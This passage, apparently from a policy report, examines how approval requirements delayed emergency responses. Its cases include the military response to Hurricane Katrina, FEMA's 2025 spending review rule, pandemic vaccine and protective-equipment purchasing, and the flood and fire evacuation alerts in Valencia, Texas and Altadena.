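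Dropping the approvals had drawbacks too. Northern Command lost track of which forces were coming, and Rowe complained by email of "unexplained marines" and of generals doing each other favors. The President ordered 7,200 troops to deploy, but Keating counted 8,800. Marines from California arrived without a mission and cleared debris in a town outside New Orleans. By the end, their general said, they were "picking up sticks in granny's yard". Part of the 82nd Airborne Division moved into an area that the National Guard was already patrolling.

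### Missing information and missing requests

Officials could not approve help until they knew it was needed. At 7 p.m. on Monday, a FEMA official reported a levee breach he had seen. The White House did not treat the breach as confirmed until after 6 a.m. on Tuesday, 11 hours later, when it received a situation report from the Department of Homeland Security, according to *A Failure of Initiative*. McHale's office had heard about two breaches at about 5 p.m. on Monday, but could not get confirmation from the Army Corps of Engineers that night. Keating woke up on Tuesday thinking that New Orleans had "dodged a bullet". The defense coordinating officer in Baton Rouge seems to have heard about a levee failure on Monday but not realized what it meant, because he didn't know the city.

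The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave more weight to this lack of information than to slow approvals. GAO's *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) lists late damage assessment, broken communications and poor planning among the main problems. The military had reconnaissance aircraft that could have shown the extent of the flooding, but no plan called for using them for this. GAO had described the same problem after Hurricane Andrew in 1992.

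The National Response Plan's annex on catastrophes allowed federal agencies to send help before a state asked, and to speed up or suspend the usual procedures. Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, could have invoked the annex on his own but never did, so joint authorization was not what prevented its use. His department later argued that the annex was meant for disasters that come with little or no warning. The House committee disagreed, and found that officials in the field had instead bypassed the procedures one by one over several days.

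Formal approval of a later request for supplies took less than an hour and a half, but it followed a day or more in which FEMA had not asked and more than a day of negotiation. By early Wednesday, FEMA's director, Michael Brown, and his coordinating officer in Louisiana had agreed that they needed the military to do more, including with food and water. The Senate committee found no evidence that FEMA told the Pentagon before Thursday. The officer who took the call said that the two departments' secretaries would have to discuss such a large job and lawyers would have to advise on it. The agencies spent Thursday and Friday working out what FEMA was asking for. FEMA completed the formal request, worth up to $1 billion, at 6:15 p.m. on Friday, and by 7:41 p.m. McHale had written that Rumsfeld agreed.

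Approval sometimes made no difference to when help arrived. England approved aircraft for eight water-rescue teams from California by 11 a.m. on Tuesday, but the aircraft could not land near New Orleans until crews had repaired the flooded airports. On Thursday morning, military aircraft began evacuating people from the city's airport. FEMA's formal request for an airlift arrived that evening, and the Joint Staff processed it on Friday. By the weekend, Pentagon officials were helping to draft FEMA's requests. McHale said that FEMA copied the drafts and sent them back to the Pentagon for action.

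### The negotiation over a joint commander

Governor Kathleen Blanco of Louisiana asked President George W. Bush on Monday for "everything you've got" and later specified 40,000 troops. She did not say whether she meant National Guard or active-duty soldiers. On Thursday Honoré, who by then commanded the federal task force, believed that the Guard had enough people on the way. Active-duty ground troops therefore arrived late partly because he judged that they weren't needed.

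The federal government also wanted a single commander for the National Guard and federal troops. Blanco refused to put her Guard under federal control, partly because she needed it for police work, which federal law generally bars federal troops from doing. On Friday she discussed command of the troops with Bush aboard Air Force One. At 11:32 that night, the White House faxed her a proposal for a "dual-hat" commander, now usually called a dual-status commander, who would answer to the governor for the Guard and to the President for federal troops. States had used National Guard officers in this role at the 2004 political conventions. This time the White House proposed Honoré, a regular Army officer, and according to the Senate committee the federal side would prevail in a conflict. Blanco declined at 8:56 a.m. on Saturday. About two hours later, Bush announced that he was sending 7,200 active-duty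 troops under a separate command.

Those troops had been ready on Friday, so the negotiation could have delayed them by about a day. Both the White House and the governor's office denied that it did. Myers said the military needed to settle who was in command before a large deployment, which suggests the negotiation might have delayed the troops. The White House would not let the Senate committee interview its staff, and the committee made no finding on why the President waited until Saturday. If the negotiation was the reason, the delay achieved nothing, because the troops went without the agreement. McHale, who had recommended the joint commander, later said he was glad the idea had failed, because an officer caught between a president and a governor would have been in an untenable position.

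### The comparison with earlier hurricanes

In *Military Support to Civilian Authorities*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Alane Kochems (2005) argued that the military had responded to Katrina at least as fast as usual. After Hurricane Andrew struck Florida on August 24, 1992, the first Army troops took three days to arrive, and 6,000 soldiers and 1,000 Marines followed on the fifth day. By that standard, the total response to Katrina was quick, with more than 27,000 troops in the area after five days. But most were from the National Guard, and only 4,631 were on active duty, fewer than had arrived by the same point after Andrew.

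Kochems's comparison is a fair answer to the claim that the Pentagon was unusually slow in 2005. It doesn't show that approval caused no delay, because earlier responses also had to wait for approval. She reports that after Hurricane Andrew, the Pentagon said it could have delivered aid on the day of the storm, but that civilian leaders did not order a large federal response until three days later. The military's usual response time may therefore already include a long authorization delay.

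### How many deaths could faster approval have prevented?

Joan Brunkard and colleagues (2008), in *Hurricane Katrina Deaths, Louisiana, 2005*, used death certificates and the records of a federal mortuary team to identify 971 deaths in Louisiana and 15 among evacuees in other states. Drowning accounted for 40 percent of the deaths in Louisiana, injuries for 25 percent and heart conditions for 11 percent. Almost half the victims were 75 or older. The certificates cover deaths from August 27 to the end of October, so they include people who died well after the rescues ended.

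Sebastiaan Jonkman and colleagues (2009), in *Loss of Life Caused by the Flooding of New Orleans After Hurricane Katrina*, studied 771 deaths in and around the city. They attributed 518, about two-thirds, to direct exposure to the flood, and most of these were drownings. Death rates were highest near the large levee breaches and where the water was deep. The other 253 people died outside the flooded area, or in hospitals and shelters within it, as medical care and living conditions broke down.

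Many of the 518 probably died within hours of the breaches on Monday, too early for any federal helicopter to have reached them, even if the Pentagon had approved its departure immediately. Faster evacuation and medical help would have had a better chance of saving some of the other 253. The number of deaths that an earlier response could have prevented could be higher or lower than 253, because some of the 518 survived the first surge of water and died later in their attics or on their roofs, while some of the 253 would have died anyway.

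The mortality data are consistent with authorization delay having killed nobody or a considerable number of people. When searchers find a body in a house weeks after a flood, the date on the death certificate is often an estimate, but here the difference between Monday morning and Tuesday afternoon is important. The studies also don't record who was waiting for which helicopter, or whether a pending approval was delaying it. Even a perfect count of the deaths that faster help would have prevented would include deaths due to missing information, late requests and flooded airports, as well as those due to slow approval.

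### Changes in the law

The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which Congress passed in October 2006, lets the President send urgent federal help without a specific request from the state when that is necessary to save lives, prevent suffering or limit severe damage. Federal officials must still notify the state and coordinate with it, but must not let this slow the delivery of critical resources. The act also told FEMA to write standard mission assignments in advance, which should reduce the number of requests that come back for rewording, and it strengthened the position of FEMA's administrator within the government. It left in place the requirement for the Secretary of Defense's approval.

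That same month, Congress went further and passed a separate law that let the President use troops to restore order after a natural disaster without a governor's request. Governors objected strongly, and Congress repealed the provision in early 2008. Dual-status commanders lasted longer, and a law signed at the end of 2011 made them the usual arrangement when National Guard and federal troops respond to a disaster together. The governor and the federal government must still both consent, but they can choose and train an officer and settle the terms before a storm. Several states used such commanders for Hurricane Sandy in 2012, so the governors and the Pentagon did not have to work out the arrangement during the disaster, as Blanco and the White House had tried to do by fax.

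The evidence that these laws sped up later responses is weak. The response to Sandy suggests that agreeing on a commander became easier, but that storm struck states whose governments were still working. Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, and the three-star general whom the Pentagon chose to lead its response arrived eight days later. Honoré had reached the Gulf Coast a day after Katrina, but Maria had wrecked the ports, airports and power grid of an island a thousand miles from the mainland. To isolate the laws' effect, researchers would need the times of request, approval and readiness for many missions before and after 2006. Changes to the approval rules have not always made them faster, either. In 2025 the Secretary of Homeland Security added an approval step for FEMA's own spending.

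## Approval of emergency spending: FEMA in 2025 and the pandemic

On June 11, 2025, Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, told her department that she would personally review every grant or contract above $100,000 before the department committed the money. She wanted to stop waste, fraud and abuse. The rule covered FEMA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and whose disaster costs run into the billions. Cohen and Williams report in *FEMA’s response to Texas flood slowed by Noem’s cost controls* that FEMA officials regarded $100,000 as "pennies".

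Earlier limits were far higher. The first, set in March 2025, required the Deputy Secretary's office to approve awards of $25 million or more, according to GAO's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations*. The limit fell to $20 million in May, according to *$99,999 DHS Contracts Balloon Under Kristi Noem’s Directive*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The June rule then cut the limit by a factor of 200.

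The rule left every existing review in place. According to minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, FEMA's contracting officers still reviewed smaller purchases, and FEMA itself still approved projects above $1 million and notified DHS, Congress and the White House. A request then went to the office of FEMA's administrator, on to DHS headquarters and finally to Noem, who asked for at least five days.

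Based on the previous three years, the trade publication ExecutiveGov expected more than 5,100 contract actions to reach Noem's office in a quarter, or about 80 each working day. At five minutes each, they would take more than six and a half hours a day, enough to cause long waits under the queue formula given earlier. DHS denied that there was such a problem, saying in August that Noem had reviewed more than 5,000 contracts since taking office and reviewed all contracts within 24 hours.

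### The wait for 1,062 requests

The best data on the waits come from the same minority staff, who work for the committee's Democrats and wanted Noem to withdraw the rule. Whistleblowers gave them FEMA's internal tracker of requests to the secretary, which covers June to September 8, 2025. The staff examined 1,062 requests and counted 1,034 as delayed or pending. Noem had approved about 13 percent, or roughly 140, after an average of three weeks.

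That last figure is less informative than it looks because it combines requests that Noem approved after a long wait with requests that had just arrived when the tracker ended. The staff also do not say how long a request had to wait to count as delayed.

The three-week average has the opposite fault, because it leaves out requests that were still pending. Suppose FEMA submits ten requests on the same day. The secretary approves three of them, after one, two and three weeks, and the other seven are still pending after five weeks. The average for the approved requests is two weeks. Even if she approved the other seven the next day, the average for all ten would be just over four weeks, and any further delay would raise it. Since the tracker covers only 89 days under the rule, the average cannot include any wait longer than that. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are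 still alive when a study ends. They count each one as having survived at least that long, and an analyst with the full tracker could treat pending requests the same way.

The staff also published 29 examples. They chose them to illustrate harm, so the examples aren't a fair sample, but the dates come from the tracker:

| Request | Submitted | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental units in Georgia after Hurricane Helene | June 26 | July 30 | 34 |
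| Armed guards for response facilities in Tennessee | July 3 | July 31 | 28 |
| Housing inspections in Arkansas | July 15 | August 2 | 18 |
| Support for rebuilding in Puerto Rico | July 28 | pending September 8 | at least 42 |
| Temporary housing after the Maui wildfires | August 4 | pending September 8 | at least 35 |
| Crisis counseling in Kentucky | August 7 | pending September 8 | at least 32 |

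These waits began after FEMA officials had decided to ask for the money, so most of the time is authorization delay if nothing else was holding up the work. Some waits were off the critical path because the requests were to reimburse contractors for housing inspections they had already done. Those waits delayed payment without holding up residents, although the staff point out that unpaid contractors may turn down the next job.

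### Rescue teams and telephone lines in the Texas floods

The Guadalupe River in central Texas rose in the early hours of Friday, July 4, 2025, and the floods killed 138 people. FEMA can call on 28 urban search and rescue teams across the country, each supposed to be able to respond within six hours. Officials told Cohen and Williams that in the past FEMA would have moved teams closer at once, but that it now needed Noem's approval. She gave it on Monday, July 7, more than 72 hours after the flooding began.

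The teams left quickly once FEMA called. In *FEMA search and rescue teams take days to reach Texas after flooding*, Todd and Williams report the dates that several teams gave them. Missouri's team left on Monday night and arrived on Tuesday. Nevada's left on Tuesday, drove for about 20 hours and began work in the field on July 11.

Nobody found a survivor after July 4, so the chance to save lives had passed within a day. Even a team that left Missouri that Friday morning would probably have arrived too late. The wait for approval delayed the search for bodies, which matters to families, but it probably didn't cause any deaths unless FEMA would otherwise have sent teams to Texas before the flood. Flash floods are hard to predict, though Texas did activate some of its own boat crews on July 2.

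The rule may not have caused even this delay. After floods in Kentucky and neighboring states in early 2025, before the rule existed, FEMA sent teams within 12 hours. But spokespeople for two of the teams that went to Texas said a wait of a few days was not unusual. Noem called the reports of delay "absolutely false". Her spokeswoman said FEMA's teams had not needed approval at first because DHS was using its other rescuers, including the Coast Guard, which rescued more than 230 people. The minority staff give July 7 as the approval date but no date for the request, so their account does not show how long the request waited.

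The evidence is better for FEMA's telephone helpline. Private contractors answer many of the calls, and FEMA renews their funding every 30 days, but it lapsed on July 5. According to the tracker, the renewal request reached DHS on July 3 and Noem approved it on July 10. NPR's *DHS took 5 days to fund Texas flooding hotline, federal records show* describes paperwork from July 6 that already mentioned the lapse, and a July 10 memo in which FEMA's acting head, David Richardson, asked Noem for the money. She approved it late that day. NPR could not establish whether either of them had known about the lapse earlier. If Noem had not, she took only hours to approve the request, which had spent most of the week in the offices below her. Deanne Criswell, who ran FEMA under President Biden, told NPR that the administrator used to be able to sign such requests alone.

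From July 6 to 10, FEMA answered about 15,000 of 55,000 calls. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* includes another explanation from FEMA officials, who said the agency had cut its reserve of call staff by about half earlier in the year, when there were few calls. A sudden surge can also overwhelm the helpline without any approval rule. After Hurricane Milton in 2024, up to 77 percent of calls in a single day went unanswered.

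Daily call counts in House Transportation Committee Democrats' *Stretched Thin* (2026) help separate these causes. On July 5, FEMA answered 3,018 of 3,027 calls. On July 6, it answered only 846 of 2,363. The loss of the contractors can explain this drop from more than 99 percent to 36 percent, but a surge cannot, because there were fewer calls than the day before. On July 7, calls surged to 16,419 and FEMA answered 16 percent. Both causes contributed that day, but the counts do not show how much each did.

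Over nine days in early July, FEMA missed 58 percent of calls, compared with 41 percent after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, according to E&E News' *FEMA said it answered the phone during the Texas floods* (2026). FEMA replied that it had prioritized people registering for aid for the first time and answered a larger share of their calls, but it declined to say how many such calls there were. The people who could not get through wanted temporary housing or money for food and clothes. People awaiting payments may also have waited longer, because FEMA moved staff from processing payments to answering phones.

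### Contracts for $99,999 and the end of the rule

Some parts of DHS appear to have avoided the review by pricing contracts just below the limit. POGO searched federal records back to October 2015 and found 18 DHS awards between $99,999 and $99,999.99, 11 of them from August 2025 or later. The Secret Service bought all-terrain vehicles for $99,999.99, and the immigration service paid the software company Palantir the same amount. None of the 11 came from FEMA, whose needs are harder to fit under the limit. DHS said that the contracts met routine needs. The 11 contracts totaled about $1.1 million, a trivial amount for DHS, but they suggest that some officials would rather make a smaller purchase than wait for approval.

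There is less evidence on what the review caught. DHS procurement officials told the nonpartisan GAO that the rule had caused some delays but had also given senior leaders a clearer view of spending and added accountability. A DHS spokeswoman credited Noem's leadership with saving more than $13.2 billion. GAO examined a different claim, that canceling contracts could avoid $10.5 billion in costs, and found that DHS had based it on the most it could have spent under those contracts. The department had taken back about $92 million. A count of wasteful requests that Noem refused would be better evidence than either figure. Her personal control also allowed favoritism. The minority staff cite ProPublica's reporting that she sped up more than $11 million for a pier in Naples, Florida, after a donor contacted her.

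Criticism came from both parties. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, told Noem at a hearing that she had failed at FEMA. President Trump fired her two days later, in March 2026. Axios' *The contracting mess Noem's leaving behind at DHS* (2026) reported that she was on track to leave dozens of contracts unsigned. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, repealed the rule on April 1. DHS kept a high-level review for contracts above $25 million, which GAO says the Deputy Secretary handles.

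*Mullin rescinds DHS $100K spending approval rule blamed for disaster response delays* (Aoun Angueira, 2026) reports that about $2.2 billion for recovery and for protection against future disasters was waiting for approval that day. On April 10, NPR's *Communities are waiting on billions in disaster funding from the Trump administration* (2026) found that most of the delayed funding had still not gone out. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, said that month that the change had already eased a "log jam", according to GovCIO's *DHS Secretary Touts New Contract Review Policy*.

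Comparing payments before and after April 1 would be a poor test of the rule because a government shutdown was under way and FEMA's disaster fund had fallen to $3.6 billion. Officials had also begun to relax the review by late March, when FEMA was already approving contracts under $10 million by itself, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Internal memos hint at Mullin’s first changes as DHS secretary*. Separately, DHS had paused and canceled grants in 2025, which delayed some projects by nearly a year, according to GAO's *DHS Grants*.

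### A field experiment in Punjab

An experiment can test how purchases go under different rules, which the FEMA records cannot show. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment run with the provincial government of Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, and about 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. These officers bought everyday supplies, such as paper and printer toner, for public offices. Ordinarily, an officer chose a seller and took delivery, but the seller was paid only after a monitor in the government's accounting office checked the paperwork and approved the payment. Monitors could keep asking for more documents.

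The researchers randomly divided the officers into four groups. The first group received more autonomy, including a cash balance of 100,000 rupees (roughly $1,000) that each officer could spend without the monitor's prior approval. For their other purchases, the monitor could demand only the documents on a fixed list. The second group could win bonuses for getting good value, the third had both the autonomy and the bonuses, and the fourth carried on as before.

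The researchers recorded the detailed features of each item so that a low price for poor-quality paper would not count as a success. Autonomy alone cut prices by about 9 percent, with no loss of quality. Bonuses had little effect on average.

The researchers also estimated how obstructive each district's monitor was from the share of purchases approved in the last month of the financial year, when unspent budgets were about to expire. Autonomy lowered prices most where monitors tended to delay approvals until that month. Where monitors were prompt, autonomy lowered prices much less, but the bonuses worked. A likely reason is that sellers charge more when they expect to wait months for payment, and an officer who can't control the delay can't negotiate away the extra charge.

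Prices fell after the check was removed, whereas theft or carelessness would have raised them, so in these districts the check was costing more than it saved. This is causal evidence, which the Katrina inquiries and the FEMA tracker don't provide. But it concerns small purchases of ordinary goods such as toner, where anyone can look up the market price and overpayment is easy to catch later. The researchers also measured the cost of delay mainly in money, not in days. The results therefore support standing delegations for small, routine purchases, such as the monthly renewal of a call-center contract, much more strongly than letting one official buy a billion dollars' worth of an unfamiliar product.

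They also give a reason to look at the particular approver before changing the rule. In Punjab, a monitor who acted promptly did little harm. The Deputy Secretary's review of very large DHS contracts might also do little harm, since it covers few contracts.

### Vaccine contracts in 2020

Governments made much larger purchases in a hurry during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2020 the European Union and Britain both ordered vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and the EU needed many more people to agree.

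In June 2020 the EU's member states authorized the European Commission, the EU's executive, to negotiate vaccine contracts for all 27. Each state had a representative on a steering board, and seven states supplied negotiators to work alongside the Commission. When a contract was ready, any state had five working days to opt out, and the Commission could sign if at least four states agreed to be bound. Although four states were enough, the negotiators wanted terms that nearly everyone would accept, including on price and on who would pay if a vaccine caused harm.

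Britain also required joint approval, but only from a few ministers in one government. Its Vaccine Taskforce, led by the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, chose the vaccines and negotiated the purchases, which a panel of ministers from several departments, including the Treasury, had to approve.

| Step | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First agreement with AstraZeneca | May 17, 2020 | June 13, 2020 (four states) |
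| Full contract with AstraZeneca | August 28, 2020 | August 27, 2020 |
| Agreement with Pfizer and BioNTech | July 20, 2020 | November 20, 2020 |
| Regulator authorizes the Pfizer vaccine | December 2, 2020 | December 21, 2020 |
| Vaccination begins | December 8, 2020 | December 27, 2020 |
| Regulator authorizes the AstraZeneca vaccine | December 30, 2020 | January 29, 2021 |
| Population with a first dose, end of March 2021 | about 46% | about 12% |

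The clearest delay from joint decision-making is the gap between the two EU dates for AstraZeneca. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands reached an agreement with the company in June, then handed the matter to the Commission, which signed 75 days later. Some of that time went into turning the outline agreement into a contract, which the four countries would have had to do anyway. The wait for Pfizer's vaccine was longer, though Britain's July agreement was also only preliminary.

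The number of doses lost to these delays is much harder to estimate. AstraZeneca was due to deliver about 120 million doses to the EU by the end of March 2021 and delivered about 30 million, largely because a Belgian factory produced less than planned. The company's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said that Britain had agreed three months earlier and so had three more months to fix such problems, which supports the case that delay mattered. But Britain had production problems too, despite agreeing early, though it got through them sooner. It had been promised 30 million doses by September 2020 and expected only 4 million by the end of that year.

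Other differences had little to do with contracts. The British regulator used an emergency power in EU law, which still applied in Britain until the end of 2020. Any member state could have used the same power, but they chose to wait for a joint authorization based on a fuller review, which took 19 days longer for the Pfizer vaccine. Britain also postponed second doses until up to 12 weeks after the first, which raised the share of people with one dose without increasing supply. Hungary, an EU member, authorized Russian and Chinese vaccines on its own, and by the end of March it had given a first dose to about a fifth of its people, well above the EU average.

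*EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (European Court of Auditors, 2022) found that the EU started buying vaccines later than Britain and the United States. It also criticized the Commission for paying too little attention to production and supply until after it had signed most of the contracts, and most of those contracts had no specific terms for supply disruptions. The report did not estimate how much of the gap in vaccinations came from the need for joint agreement. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, acknowledged that the EU moves more slowly than a single country, comparing the country to a speedboat and the EU to a tanker. Joint purchasing probably delayed the EU by weeks, perhaps a couple of months for some contracts, and factory output and dosing policy probably account for much of the rest of the gap in March.

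Economists at the insurer Allianz and its subsidiary Euler Hermes estimated in February 2021 that the EU was five weeks behind schedule on vaccination and that this would cost it about €90 billion in lost output that year, or roughly €77 billion for a month's delay. The estimate depends on governments lifting restrictions as vaccination proceeds, and it does not cover deaths.

Joint purchasing also had benefits. It kept 27 governments from bidding against each other, and small countries got vaccines at the same time as Germany. It may also have lowered prices. A Belgian minister revealed in December 2020 that the EU was paying €12 for a dose of the Pfizer vaccine, while the United States was paying $19.50, or about €16. A saving of €4 on each of 900 million doses, two for every person in the EU, would be €3.6 billion. A day and a half of delay would have wiped out that saving, by the Allianz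 estimate. Avoiding a contest between rich and poor members was probably worth more, though nobody can reliably estimate how much.

### British protective equipment

Britain bought masks, gowns and gloves in the same months with fewer safeguards and much less success. Hospitals were close to running out in the spring of 2020, and other countries were buying too. British law lets public bodies buy without competition in cases of extreme urgency, which is a kind of standing delegation. By the end of July 2020, the government had awarded £10.5 billion of pandemic contracts without competition, the National Audit Office (2020) found in *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic*.

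Officials still had to approve contracts awarded without competition, and the Treasury controlled the budget. But the auditors found that the government had awarded 71 contracts for protective equipment, worth £1.5 billion, before it had a standard procedure for checking suppliers' finances and backgrounds. It also set up a "high-priority lane" for offers that came through ministers, members of parliament and senior officials. About one in ten suppliers in that lane won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred outside it. In 2022 the High Court ruled the preferential treatment unlawful, although it thought the two companies in the case would probably have won contracts anyway. Matt Hancock, the former health secretary, told the Covid-19 Inquiry in March 2025 that the lane was a way of handling an overwhelming number of offers.

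Between February and July 2020 the health department and its partners spent £12.5 billion on 32 billion items of protective equipment, five times what they would have cost at 2019 prices. Only 2.6 billion items had reached frontline services by the end of July, according to another National Audit Office report of 2020, *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Much of the equipment officials had bought quickly was still on its way, or in storage, when the first wave ended.

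The losses were enormous. In its accounts for 2020–21, the health department wrote £8.7 billion off the value of its protective equipment, for reasons that differ a good deal in how far better checks could have helped:

| Reason | Amount |
|---|---|
| Market prices had fallen | £4.7 billion |
| Not suitable for use in the health service | £2.6 billion |
| More than the service could use before it expired | £0.75 billion |
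| Defective | £0.67 billion |

More than half of this sum was mostly the cost of buying during a shortage, and a second approver in April 2020 could not have lowered the world price of gloves. Unsuitable and defective purchases came to about £3.3 billion, and an approver with technical knowledge might have stopped some of them. One who asked how many gowns hospitals needed might have reduced the surplus and some of the loss from falling prices. The total write-down later rose to £9.9 billion, out of about £13.6 billion spent.

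Fraud seems to have been a small part of the loss. The health department estimated it at 0.5 to 5 percent of spending on protective equipment, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of PPE contracts* (2022). On £13 billion, that would be £65 million to £650 million. The range is wide because the department knew little about many of its suppliers.

Whether another check would have been worth the wait depends on how long it would have taken. An expert needs hours or days to compare a gown's certificates with the specification, and most of the equipment took weeks or months to arrive, though a seller with other buyers might not have held an offer open for long. Evidence from Hungary also favors open competition. Szucs (2023), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that when officials had more freedom to choose bidders, they paid higher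 prices and picked less productive firms. This is nearly the reverse of the result from Punjab, but both can be right because the Punjabi officers were freed from a slow monitor and the Hungarian officials from open competition.

The government's case against PPE Medpro shows the weakness of leaving checks until afterwards. The company, which had come through the high-priority lane, sold the health department 25 million surgical gowns for £122 million in 2020. The department rejected the gowns after delivery because it could not be sure they were sterile. In October 2025 the High Court ordered PPE Medpro to repay the full price, but the company had begun insolvency proceedings the day before.

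## Approval of public warnings and evacuation orders

A public warning can become useless within minutes. In the United States, some warnings need no approval beyond the forecaster's office. When the National Weather Service issues a serious flash flood warning, FEMA's alerting system automatically checks the sender's credentials and passes the message to phone companies and broadcasters without a county official's approval.

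Evacuation orders usually involve more people. In Los Angeles County in January 2025, commanders at a fire chose the zones to evacuate and told a representative of the county's Office of Emergency Management at the command post. The representative called or texted a colleague in the emergency operations center, who entered the zones into the alert software and sent the message. These steps took 20 to 30 minutes, compared with 30 to 60 under the previous system, according to the Associated Press's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025).

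The times in four well-documented cases are as follows:

| Message | Need raised | Sent | Whose approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valencia phone alert, October 29, 2024 | after 5 p.m. | 8:11 p.m. | one regional minister |
| Orders for west Altadena, January 8, 2025 | 2:18 a.m. | 3:25 a.m. | fire commanders |
| Kerr County phone alert, July 4, 2025 | 4:22 a.m. | about 90 minutes later | a dispatch supervisor |
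| Hawaii missile correction, January 13, 2018 | 8:10 a.m. | 8:45 a.m. | nobody outside the state agency |

None of the four messages formally needed two signatures, so most of the lost time had other causes.

### Valencia: one minister and a long meeting

Floods on October 29, 2024, killed about 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The national weather agency had issued its highest warning for parts of the province at about 7:30 that morning. But in Spain, regional governments send emergency alerts to phones, and in Valencia the decision belonged to Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge of emergencies.

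Pradas convened a meeting of emergency officials at 5 p.m., with some national officials joining by video. Witnesses later told a judge that officials had raised the idea of a phone alert well before it went out, and that the discussion of what it should say took a long time. One question was whether the region could legally tell people to stay indoors. The alert went out at 8:11 p.m., when many of the victims were already trapped or dead.

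Pradas had to consult the others but did not need their consent, so she could have ended the discussion at any time. She may not have known her own powers well. In a television interview a week later, she said she had learned of the phone alert system only on the evening of the flood, then corrected herself. The river authority also sent no email about the Poyo ravine, where the deadliest flood was building, for about two and a half hours, until it reported an enormous flow at 6:43 p.m. The alert went out 88 minutes after that email, and this delay is the hardest to excuse.

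In March 2025 the investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, named Pradas and her deputy Emilio Argüeso as suspects in a negligent homicide case. She considered the alert late and its content wrong. The regional president, Carlos Mazón, who had spent much of the afternoon at lunch with a journalist, announced his resignation that November. He kept his seat in the regional parliament, so only the region's high court can investigate him. Parliamentary committees have held separate inquiries.

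### Kerr County: waiting for a supervisor

Floods on the Guadalupe River killed more than 115 people in Kerr County in July 2025. The Weather Service sent a flash flood warning to phones at 1:14 a.m. and declared a flash flood emergency at 4:03. The county had its own system, CodeRED, which could call and text residents.

At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter asked a dispatcher to send a CodeRED alert telling people in the town of Hunt to find higher ground. The dispatcher replied, "Stand by, we have to get that approved with our supervisor." Some residents received a message about 90 minutes later, and others did not receive one until after 10 a.m.

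This is the clearest approval step in the four cases. However, the recording does not show when the supervisor answered, so some of the 90 minutes may have gone into preparing the message. The county's emergency management coordinator was ill and asleep at that hour, and its chief executive, the county judge, was out of town. With a standing delegation, such as a rule that dispatchers send a CodeRED message whenever the Weather Service declares a flash flood emergency, the message would have gone out soon after 4:03. That would still have been too late for some people, because the river had already reached camps and houses upstream.

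State legislators questioned the county's officials at a hearing in Kerrville on July 31, 2025, and Texas later passed laws on flood sirens and camp safety. In November 2025, families sued Camp Mystic, a summer camp where 27 girls and counselors died, and its owners. The lawsuits focus more on the camp's failure to evacuate than on the county's approval of alerts.

### Altadena: 150 minutes west of Lake Avenue

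The Eaton fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on January 7, 2025, in the mountains above Altadena, a community near Los Angeles, and killed 19 people. The first evacuation orders, at 7:26 p.m., covered neighborhoods east of Lake Avenue. People west of the avenue received no order until 3:25 the next morning.

Two consulting firms have reconstructed the night for Los Angeles County, with McChrystal Group reviewing the whole alert system and Citygate Associates investigating the orders for west Altadena. The first confirmed house fire west of the avenue was at 12:55 a.m., according to an extract from McChrystal's review that the county published. Citygate found, in the county's *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), that a chief at the command post heard on the radio at 2:18 that the fire was running west and saw at once that more zones needed orders. The list of zones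 reached the emergency operations center at about 3:00, and staff there sent the orders at 3:25.

Of the 150 minutes, 83 passed before the commanders recognized the danger, 42 while they and the emergency office's representative settled the zones, and 25 in the operations center. The first 83 minutes were lost mainly because the commanders lacked information. Wind had grounded all aircraft since 6:45 p.m., smoke cut visibility to perhaps 50 to 75 yards in places, and the commanders did not have the satellite maps that investigators used later. Citygate does not describe anyone withholding consent during the other 67 minutes. The emergency office's role was to pass the order on, but a handover takes time even when nobody refuses. Only four of the office's staff had training on the new alert software.

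There may also have been an earlier request. Fire department staff in the field recalled suggesting to commanders, a little before midnight, that evacuation orders go out for the foothills as far west as La Cañada, but the commanders did not remember this. If it happened, the people who saw the need waited about four hours for somebody with the power to act, far longer than in any other version of events. The texts that followed the call mention only two zones in Sierra Madre, to the east, which already had orders. McChrystal Group therefore amended its account in *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) to state that the texts do not confirm the request. They don't rule it out either, since the call lasted six minutes and nobody has produced a recording.

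Citygate concluded that the commanders had not failed to act and could not reasonably have ordered the evacuation sooner. Survivors objected that the county had hired Citygate and that the firm relied heavily on fire department insiders. In HeySoCal's *Investigation finds no fault in Eaton Fire evacuation decisions* (2026), one resident said her order came at 5:45 a.m., so it was misleading to say west Altadena was ordered out at 3:25. Her account fits McChrystal Group's *Timeline Overview of Eaton Fire*, which lists further orders at 5:15 and 5:42.

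The state auditor's findings of December 1, 2026, are more critical of the county. *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) reports that nine groups of zones received phone alerts only when the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived, and that all 19 deaths were in those nine groups. Citygate argues in defense that the 3:25 orders came before the main fire front crossed Lake Avenue. Both accounts can be true, because the front was only about two blocks east of the avenue at 3:53 and embers had been starting fires ahead of it for hours.

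McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found the county's rules on who decides evacuations "unclear and contradictory". *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations* (Nicchitta, 2026), a report by the county's chief executive, says revised evacuation procedures were still under review in August 2026. But the fire department has already adopted a rule that could save more time than a faster approval. Whenever it orders a zone to evacuate, the neighboring zones now go on evacuation warning, which advises people to prepare or leave early. Two zones immediately east of Lake Avenue received orders at 9:00 p.m. that night. Under the new rule, people just across the avenue would have received a warning at about the same time, more than six hours before their order, without anyone having to know where the fire was heading.

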